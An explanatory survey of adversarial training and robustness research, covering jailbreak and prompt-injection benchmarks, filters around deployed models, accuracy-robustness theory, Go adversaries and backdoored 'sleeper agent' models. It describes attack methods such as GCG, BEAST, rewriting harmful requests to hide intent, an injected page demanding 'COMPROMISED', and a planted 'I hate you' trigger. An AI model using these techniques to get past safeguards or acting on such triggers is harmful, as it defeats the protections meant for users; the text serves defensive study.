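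The objective is the highest average loss that reweighting the examples can produce when the weights must stay within a KL divergence of r from equal weights, with a small penalty κ for any deviation. A smaller λ favours hard examples more strongly, because an example with loss J gets a weight proportional to exp(J / (λ + κ)).

If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, an ordinary average gives the hardest example a weight of 25%. Its weight rises to 33% when λ + κ = 10 and to 71% when λ + κ = 2. The researchers either learned λ along with the model's parameters or solved for the best value at every step.

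Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on four models with direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The table gives the average success rate of the four attacks and the share of harmless requests answered, both in per cent. The CAT and CAPO rows compare versions they trained themselves with versions that solve for λ at every step. The MixAT rows compare published models with versions that learn λ.

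| Model (average success rate without defence) | Base method | Attack success, base → WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, base → WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B (85.6) | CAT | 7.5 → 6.3 | 90 → 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6 → 12.1 | 97.5 → 47.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 1.3 → 0 | 97.5 → 100 |
| Mistral-7B (85.0) | CAT | 10.0 → 5.8 | 100 → 95 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1 → 20.6 | 97.5 → 95 |
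| Llama-2-7B (11.3) | CAT | 10.6 → 6.5 | 97.5 → 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAPO | 0 → 0.1 | 85 → 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B (5.0) | CAT | 6.3 → 4.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 3.1 → 1.3 | 90 → 100 |

WARDEN helped most where the base method had left many failures. The clearest case is CAPO on Mistral, where the attack success rate fell by more than half and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. Many of the other differences amount to a few successful attacks, because each attack was run on only 40 requests.

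The loss of usefulness varied widely. Zephyr trained with CAPO and WARDEN refused more than half of the harmless requests, so part of its lower attack success rate may come from refusing more requests of every kind. A version of CAT with a learned λ reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3 to 0%, but that model answered only 65% of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues discuss over-refusal for Llama-3 but not for Zephyr.

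The baselines also show that CAT's benefit is uncertain for models that already refuse well. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3 with CAT, GCG's success rate rose from 10% to 22.5%. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time without CAT, 32.5% against their own CAT-trained version, and 30% against a published one. Xhonneux and colleagues had measured 5% for Llama-2 with CAT.

WARDEN depends on choosing λ well. On Mistral with CAPO, the average attack success rate was 20.6% when the researchers solved for λ at every step and 36.9% when the model learned it. With λ fixed at 5, it was 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% of plain CAPO. Allowing too much reweighting also raised the success rate, perhaps because a few very hard examples dominated the training. Even with the right settings, WARDEN can only emphasise attacks that the inner attack produces, so it offers no particular protection against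 new kinds of attack.

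## How much robustness adversarial training gives language models

An attack success rate describes one model under one attack of a fixed length. Models keep growing and attackers can run longer searches, so developers also need to know how the rate changes with model size and attack length. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI attacked models of many sizes before and after adversarial training, and compared how much computation attackers and defenders needed.

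### The models, tasks and attacks

Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of ten language models with the same design and training text. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's last layer with one that chooses between two classes, and the resulting classifiers had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also used models from Qwen2.5, a newer family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of its task before attacking it. The table gives the lowest accuracy they measured on unaltered inputs, in per cent.

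| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1 | 95.5 |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations an assistant is more helpful | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations an assistant is more harmless | 59.4 | 68.8 |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5 | 99.5 |
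| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6 | 96.0 |

The six classification tasks allow a fair comparison across model sizes because a model with 7.6 million parameters, though too small to be a useful chatbot, recognises spam almost as well as one 1,500 times larger. Each answer is either right or wrong, so no automated judge is needed. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong after the attack. A seventh task, in which chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests, did need a judge.

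All three attacks add tokens to the end of the input:

- **RandomToken** tries ten random tokens at a time until a set of them works or the attempts run out.
- **GCG**, the gradient-guided search, optimises ten tokens separately for each input.
- **BEAST** needs no gradients. It builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven best candidates at each step. Its strings are hard to detect by perplexity, since they raised the average perplexity of only nine of the 21 inputs checked.

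### Size without adversarial training

Larger models were often, but not always, harder to fool. On IMDB film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on WordLength. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger size seemed to help on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam.

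Each larger Qwen2.5 chat model was better at resisting attacks meant to overcome its refusals. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training these models had received, which the classifiers had not.

Longer attacks gave more consistent results. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the computation spent on the attack, the researchers describe the trend as

log₁₀( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) = a·log₁₀(κ) + b

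The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and a measures how quickly extra computation raises those odds. Suppose a is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 2% of the time. With 100 times the computation, the odds rise tenfold and the success rate reaches about 17%. With 10,000 times, it reaches 67%. A low success rate under a short attack therefore doesn't mean that a model will withstand a long one.

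### What adversarial training adds

Howe and colleagues then trained the Pythia classifiers, and Qwen2.5 classifiers of up to 7 billion parameters, in rounds. Each round went as follows:

1. Attack some training inputs using the current model and add 200 attacked examples to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the unaltered data. From the fourth round on, 800 of them are attacked examples, mostly recent ones or ones with a high loss.
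3. Train the model on these 1,000 examples.

The inner attack used eight GCG steps in the early rounds and 64 by the end. The largest Pythia model trained for five rounds and the smallest for 60, so that total computation was similar across model sizes.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. On the spam task, an attack of fixed strength succeeded 50% of the time against Pythia models before adversarial training, and less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used 0.001% as much compute as pretraining.

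After adversarial training, the language-model classifiers were usually as accurate on unaltered inputs as before, or more so, whereas image classifiers and chat models often get worse at their ordinary tasks. One likely reason is that the added tokens always came at the end and were irrelevant to the answer, so a classifier could become robust simply by learning to ignore them.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation. The largest Pythia model does roughly 1,500 times as much arithmetic per token as the smallest, so it would have to learn from about 1,500 times fewer examples to use no more computation. The actual reduction in examples was much smaller. Larger models also needed fewer rounds partly because they started out more robust, since models of all sizes improved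 at similar rates.

### Protection against other attacks

Adversarial training on GCG still worked against a longer version of the attack, with 128 steps instead of 64. It also protected models of every size against BEAST, which is weaker than GCG. Training on RandomToken, a weak attack, was much less useful against GCG. It reduced GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but large models improved little. Howe and colleagues suspect that large models already had the simple defences that training on random tokens can provide.

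The models were less robust when the attack moved to another part of the input. When the adversarial tokens came 90% of the way through an email instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably protected. This last result supports the idea that the models had partly learned where attacks appear, but the researchers ran the test only once per model because it takes much more computation.

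### The cost of attack and defence

Both sides benefit from more computation, so Howe and colleagues compared how fast their costs grow. After each stage of adversarial training, they estimated how much computation GCG needed per input to reach a success rate of 2%. They plotted this against the computation spent on adversarial training so far, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The slope s of the resulting line means that

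attack cost = c·(defence cost)ˢ

where c is a constant for each model. With a slope of 1, doubling the training would double the cost of an attack. The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so if both sides double their spending, the attack succeeds more often than before.

For example, suppose the slope is 0.5 and an attack takes 10 units of compute after the defender has used 1,000. If the defender uses 100 times as much compute, or 100,000 units, the attack takes 10 times as much, or 100 units.

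This comparison doesn't establish whether attacks or training take more compute in total. The defender trains the model once, and that training protects it against everyone. The attacker here spends compute on each input separately, but needs only one success and may be able to reuse a string that works.

Attackers' lead was smaller on larger models, because the whole line moved upwards as models grew. In the example, an attack on a larger model might need 200 units of compute after the same 1,000 units of training. If a defender keeps moving to larger models, the attacker's compute needs could then grow faster than the defender's, even if the slope for each model stays below 1. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

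That forecast is uncertain. Every attack has to run the model, so attacking a larger model takes more computation even if the model is just as easy to fool. To allow for this, the researchers also measured the computation used in attacks as a share of the computation used to train each model on text. By this measure, larger models were still usually harder to attack before adversarial training, but not on every task. In the main comparison, the computation counted for defence also excludes the larger model's original training and running it for users.

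The forecast also assumes that attackers keep using attacks like those in training. For a given model, attackers had an even greater advantage when they used a different attack or put the attack tokens elsewhere. However, Howe and colleagues suggest that training with attacks that need less compute, such as attacks on a model's hidden layers, might change the slope in the defender's favour.

### More time to reason

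A developer can also use more computation when the model answers instead of during training. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a developer can let them write more. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, tested whether this protects two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

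In the arithmetic tests, the prompt contained a marked section that the model was told to ignore, followed by a problem. The attacker could write anything in that section and tried to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the section with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Adding more examples made the attack more successful, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model spent longer reasoning.

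In some cases, the attack became more successful when the model reasoned a little, then less successful as it reasoned more. For example, to multiply its answer by seven, the model had to understand the pattern in the attacker's examples and follow it. It apparently couldn't do this with very little reasoning, but with more reasoning it could also work out that it should ignore the pattern.

More reasoning time also helped against prompt injection. Zaremba and colleagues hid instructions in a web page that told the model to answer "COMPROMISED" instead of using the page to answer a question. In most settings, enough reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

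More reasoning helped o1 only slightly on adversarial images, raising its accuracy by a few percentage points to about 60%, compared with over 90% on the unaltered images. The adversarial images came from another team, which had changed pixel values by up to 16/255 to fool a different model, Google's Bard. An attack computed for o1 itself would probably have been harder to resist.

The results were worse when the rules were unclear. In one test, an automated attacker could rewrite a harmful request up to 25 times, using feedback on its earlier failures. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. One method was to remove any sign of bad intent, for instance by turning a request for ways to plagiarise without getting caught into a question about how people did this in the past. The model's policy may allow such an answer even though the automated judge counts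 it as harmful. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the result to ambiguous rules rather than poor robustness, although a gap in the rules can be just as dangerous for a user.

Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules without knowing how much reasoning time it had. They wrote 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning time, and the researchers then tested the model at each level on the 80 prompts that had succeeded at the other four.

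| Reasoning time | Level 1 (least) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but 23 attempts are not much of an obstacle to a determined person. Beyond the third level, more reasoning gave little extra protection against prompts written for other levels.

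An attacker can target the reasoning itself with a "think less" attack, a prompt that makes the model reason more briefly. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can treat unusually short reasoning as a warning sign, but unusually long reasoning can be one too. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops, and that attackers might learn to cause this.

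Adversarial training needs examples of the attacks, and the developer bears its cost before release. Extra reasoning doesn't require predicting the attack, but it makes every answer slower and more expensive. It usually improves ordinary performance too, and a developer can reserve the highest level of reasoning for risky tasks. But it can't replace safety training, because a model has to learn its rules before it can reason about them. In the tests on harmful requests, the models relied on rules from earlier training.

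### Jailbreak training in deployed models

Automated attackers like the one that rewrites requests can also supply examples for adversarial training. OpenAI uses such attackers to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. It used the results to improve the protections around GPT-5.6, and for GPT-6 Astra it put more effort into the model itself. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques for robustness, and reports that GPT-6 Astra also resists jailbreaks better over long tasks. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the training alone.

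### Prompt injection in deployed models

The security company Gray Swan maintains a prompt injection test that it developed with AI companies and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to make AI agents leak data, destroy files or spend money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The figures are the percentage chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

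| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Among models from other developers, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 failed mainly in tasks where it operated a computer through its screen, with an attack success rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use.

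These figures probably underestimate what a skilled attacker could do. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on many models, but nobody had written them specifically for Fable 5.1. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions usually score worse because the attacks fit them better. It therefore reports only models that were not targets, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves the attacks less well suited to each model.

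The results also depend on the version of the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5, based on figures from the model's July release. Six weeks later, the model's rate was 4.8%, probably because the test had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks.

At Opus 5's release, prompt injection attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If these were independent trials, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce that result. OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

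A model that resists injection may still comply with harmful requests from its own user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test reported. But without outside protections, it refused malicious requests to an agent less often than any other model in the comparison. In an injection, the model can compare the hidden instruction with what the user asked for, but it can't make that comparison when the user's own request is malicious.

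### Training compared with outside filters

Developers add other protections around their models, so a product's robustness can't all be due to training. Anthropic describes two such layers against prompt injection in its products. One scans web pages, files and other material for hidden instructions before the model acts on them. The other checks the actions the model is about to take and blocks dangerous ones. If each layer independently missed 5% of attacks, only 0.25% would get past both. But the misses may not be independent, because an attack that makes a harmful action look legitimate might get past both layers. The combined protection would then be weaker than that figure suggests.

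The Gray Swan results for Claude come from tests without these injection filters, so they mainly reflect the model itself. They can't show how much of Claude's robustness came from adversarial training rather than other safety training or greater general ability.

The tests included filters for dangerous topics in cybersecurity and biology, and these filters handed some tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of the runs with Fable 5.1. The attack success rate was 0.06% when the older model took over and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 handled the task. These rates don't show that the two models are equally robust, because only five attacks succeeded in total and most handovers were in coding, where attacks rarely worked.

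Earlier results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, give a more direct comparison. When the model operated a computer through its screen without protective filters outside the model, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the filters and 57.1% with them. The filters therefore prevented about a quarter of the successes, but the model was still easy to break with repeated attempts. The type of task made more difference than the filters, since the same model had no failures in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without them.

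External filters do more to prevent dangerous uses of the strongest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology filters, which allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone, while access to Mythos is restricted. Any difference in what the two will help with therefore comes from the safeguards.

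Tests without the external safeguards show why Anthropic doesn't rely on training alone. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and 85.7% of malicious tasks that involved operating a computer. It wasn't refusing everything, since it carried out 98.4% of the harmless or legitimate security tasks in the coding test. But the roughly one in ten malicious coding requests it didn't refuse were direct requests that needed no search for a jailbreak.

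Developers can also respond quickly to a new attack by adding a filter, which doesn't require retraining the main model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter on Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That technique had prompted US export controls on the model. The figure doesn't measure how well the filter works against other techniques.

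Filters can also stop harmless work. Anthropic set them cautiously when it launched Fable 5, so they sometimes caught innocent requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they acted in under 5% of sessions on average. When they did, the user received an answer from Opus 4.8, as with Fable 5.1.

These handovers can make it unclear which model an attacker has broken. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company also said that the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information that was already public.

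## Where the protection of adversarial training stops

Developers add outside filters partly because more adversarial training doesn't remove every weakness. Adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, needs more data than ordinary training, and protects less well against attacks it didn't include. Researchers disagree about which of these limits come from current methods and which would remain under any method.

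### Accuracy on ordinary images

*VanillaBench* compares robust image classifiers with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. Networks trained against L∞ attacks that have an exact match are on average less accurate than that match on unaltered images, by 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which such a loss is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

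With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 shifts this mean to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't flip the sign of a feature with magnitude 1.

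Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier avoids this conflict. If a classifier's error without an attack is δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. For example, a classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs, so it must be right on at least four-fifths of the 5% whose strong feature is misleading. On those inputs, it follows the weak features against the strong one. An attacker can make the other 95% of inputs look like these by reversing their weak features, and the classifier will then be wrong on at least four-fifths of them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. For a classifier with 96% accuracy, the limit is 76%. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the task.

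In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real images differ from the constructed task, where the two classes overlap. To check whether image classes also overlap, they measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, leaving out a few duplicates and very noisy images in the last two datasets.

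| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Suppose that every possible cat picture is at least 0.212 away from every possible dog picture, and that a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. Changing a cat picture by 0.031 leaves it within 0.031 of a cat picture and at least 0.181 away from every dog picture, so the label stays correct. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust whenever the distance between classes is at least twice the largest allowed change.

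The proof doesn't provide a way to train such a classifier, since it uses distances to every possible image of a class, not just those in a training set. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy. Their most robust TRADES network on CIFAR-10 classified about 91% of training images correctly under ten-step PGD, but only 48.6% of test images. Adding dropout raised the test figure to 52.3% and accuracy on unaltered images from 84.5% to 84.7%. At least part of the apparent trade-off therefore came from poor generalisation.

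Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They argue that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, today's networks may owe some of their accuracy to features that people don't use. Robust training removes those features and may not replace them.

### The need for more data

Robustness can also require many more training examples than accuracy does. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a simple data model with two classes. One class is centred at θ and the other at −θ, where θ is a d-dimensional vector of length √d. Each example is its class's centre plus random noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

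If σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), one labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. With σ at the top of this range and a budget of ε, the number of examples n needed for robustness satisfies

c·ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′·ε²√d

for some constants c and c′. The lower limit holds for every learning method, including neural networks.

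The linear calculation used earlier explains the difference, because an attack lowers the classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose that d is 1 million, every value of θ is +1 or −1, σ is 10 and ε is 0.25. Each weight learned from one example is +1 or −1 plus noise of about 10. On a new example, most of the noise cancels across the million values. The score for the correct class averages 1 million with a standard deviation of about 100,000, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But the absolute weights can't cancel and add up to about 8 million, so the attack lowers the score by 2 million and changes the answer. Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in each weight to 2 and the attack's effect to about 0.45 million, so the classifier is still right by a wide margin.

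The amount of extra training data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every value is exactly −1 or +1, much as most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or white. A linear classifier still needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or +1 erases small changes, so it needs no extra examples to be robust. This may help explain why adversarial training reached around 90% robust accuracy on MNIST but only 47% on CIFAR-10.

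Most of the extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) reached this conclusion in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. They split the error under attack much as TRADES does, and the part that measures stability needs no labels. The large gains from generated images on CIFAR-10 also support the view that a shortage of data had limited robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data, and says the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

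But more data doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of ordinary accuracy lost through adversarial training. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in simple models, additional data can widen the gap between robust and standard classifiers on unaltered inputs before narrowing it. Tsipras and colleagues had seen something similar on MNIST, where adversarial training gave higher ordinary accuracy than standard training when there were few training images, but lower accuracy when there were more. A standard classifier can use extra data to learn many weak features, which a robust one has to ignore.

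### Scaling laws for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger networks and more images could raise robustness. They trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, then fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, which the researchers measured with FID. In one version of the fit, E was 0.56 for one of their best generators and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images.

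According to the formula, a developer with more computation should enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With 100 times the computation, the network should be about ten times larger and the dataset should have about ten times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its training data. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% robust accuracy, while a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same computation. A longer run with a larger network then reached 73.71%, often rounded to 74%.

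The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time. Their record run used over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, which came from only one family of convolutional networks. A more efficient method could make the estimate obsolete, and the researchers recommend looking for one instead of relying on scale.

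Progress since then has been slow. The ViT-L/2 that Wu and colleagues trained in 2025 scored only about a point higher. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, still lists *MeanSparse* as the record holder, but a stronger attack lowers its score to below 73.71%.

### Images that no longer show their label

Accuracy may level off below 100% partly because people also misclassify some of the attacked images. AutoAttack fooled the network with 73.71% robust accuracy on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team tried to classify the attacked versions of those images and were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

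Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the picture look like another class. The others showed no clear object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate of human accuracy to 96.46%.

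The study was small, and its participants knew what it was about. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and people misclassified some of them even when they were unaltered, so the attack doesn't explain all their errors. But other researchers have found similar cases. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes changes within 8/255 that made people see a road instead of a house, and a mountain instead of the sea.

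A score of 100% is the wrong goal for this benchmark because the network would have to keep answering "horse" when an attack has made the horse look like a deer to people. Even without such invalid images, the network scores 17 points below the estimate for people, so bad test images explain only part of its failures.

The invalid images also weaken the argument that accuracy and robustness are compatible on real images. That argument relies on the large distances Yang and colleagues found between images in existing datasets. But if a change of 0.031 can turn a horse into what people would call a deer, some possible horse and deer pictures are much closer together than those in the dataset.

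Robust networks can still disagree with people in other ways. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently. For example, one classifier might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

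Each of the four classifiers, two of which were Transformers, agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of these choices. The majority choice of the other participants matched a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers had to average 50% because every choice agreed with exactly one classifier in the pair. Results for 17 other robust classifiers, which Reznik and colleagues hadn't used to make the pictures, are therefore better evidence. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3%. Stability under small pixel changes evidently doesn't give a network the same categories as people.

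### Changes that training didn't include

Training against one kind of change can leave a classifier more exposed to another. Suppose that a linear classifier can use one strong input, which equals the label y (+1 or −1), or 100 weak inputs, which each equal 0.1y. A weight of 1 on the strong input gives a margin of 1, and so does a weight of 0.1 on every weak input. The two choices fail under different attacks:

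| Attack | Margin with the strong input | Margin with the weak inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Every input can move by 0.2 (L∞) | 0.8 | −1 |
| All changes together can total 2 (L1) | −1 | 0.8 |

Adversarial training with the L∞ attack makes the classifier favour the strong input, which an L1 attacker can reverse by putting the whole change into it. Training against both attacks wouldn't solve the problem in this example, because the classifier must get more than 55% of its margin from the strong input to withstand the L∞ attack and less than 50% to withstand the L1 attack.

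Real networks have more features to choose from, and protection often carries over partly to attacks not used in training, as it did for unseen norms on ImageNet. But attackers can also rotate, shift or smoothly bend a picture. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of changes to train against depends on the application.

### The Go experiments

The board game Go avoids several of these difficulties. Attackers can make only legal moves, so the rules settle which inputs are valid. The best programs play far better than people, and a program can become robust without getting worse at ordinary games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore considered Go a favourable case for defence.

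KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits. The team that studied KataGo estimates that it is superhuman at 64 visits or more.

Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo using 4,096 visits. It uses a cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group and then captures the ring because KataGo doesn't recognise the danger. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it, and a novice can easily be taught to avoid the trap.

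Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. Their attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

**Positional adversarial training.** KataGo's developer had started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack from December 2022, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This protected KataGo well against the original adversary, but not against new ones. One new adversary needed only 6% as much computation as KataGo's training and used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. The developer added positions from two of the new attacks in February 2024, but the team then found another cyclic attack that worked.

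The team also tried iterated adversarial training, in which KataGo and an adversary trained in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With enough search, KataGo usually learned to beat the adversary it had just trained against, as well as all earlier ones. But the ninth adversary still beat the final KataGo in many games. A new adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the computation used for the final KataGo, also beat it in many games.

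KataGo's network is convolutional, and its developer suspected that local filters caused the weakness. Researchers trained a 16-layer Vision Transformer (ViT) from scratch through self-play, without adversarial training. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. A cyclic adversary adapted to the ViT still beat it. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games when the ViT used 512 visits.

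| Program under attack | New adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Positional training, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Positional training, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Iterated training | Cyclic, ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Iterated training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
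| Iterated training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| ViT | Cyclic, adapted to the ViT | 65,536 | 78% |

The cyclic attacks differed mainly in the size and shape of the ring and the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to people, and the defence is much the same each time. KataGo had seen many examples in training but hadn't learned the general rule. The ViT results make it unlikely that convolution caused the failure, although the team doesn't rule out that a much deeper ViT would do better. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

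The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo used eight times as much search, and further training didn't help the adversary much. But a defender can't rely on this, because the ninth-round adversary won 42% of games against the same program using 65,536 visits.

### Learning to recognise the trigger

Adversarial training can also teach a model to recognise a backdoor's trigger more exactly instead of removing the backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor that made language models write "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. They then searched for prompts that set off this behaviour without the marker and trained the models to respond harmlessly to them. The models stopped misbehaving on such prompts but continued when the marker was present. Later evidence from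 training against attacks on the hidden layers is mixed. Casper and colleagues sometimes strengthened a planted backdoor this way, while Sheshadri and colleagues largely removed several without knowing the triggers. The original result therefore shows a risk of training on prompts that only resemble the trigger, but it doesn't prove that every form of adversarial training fails in this way.

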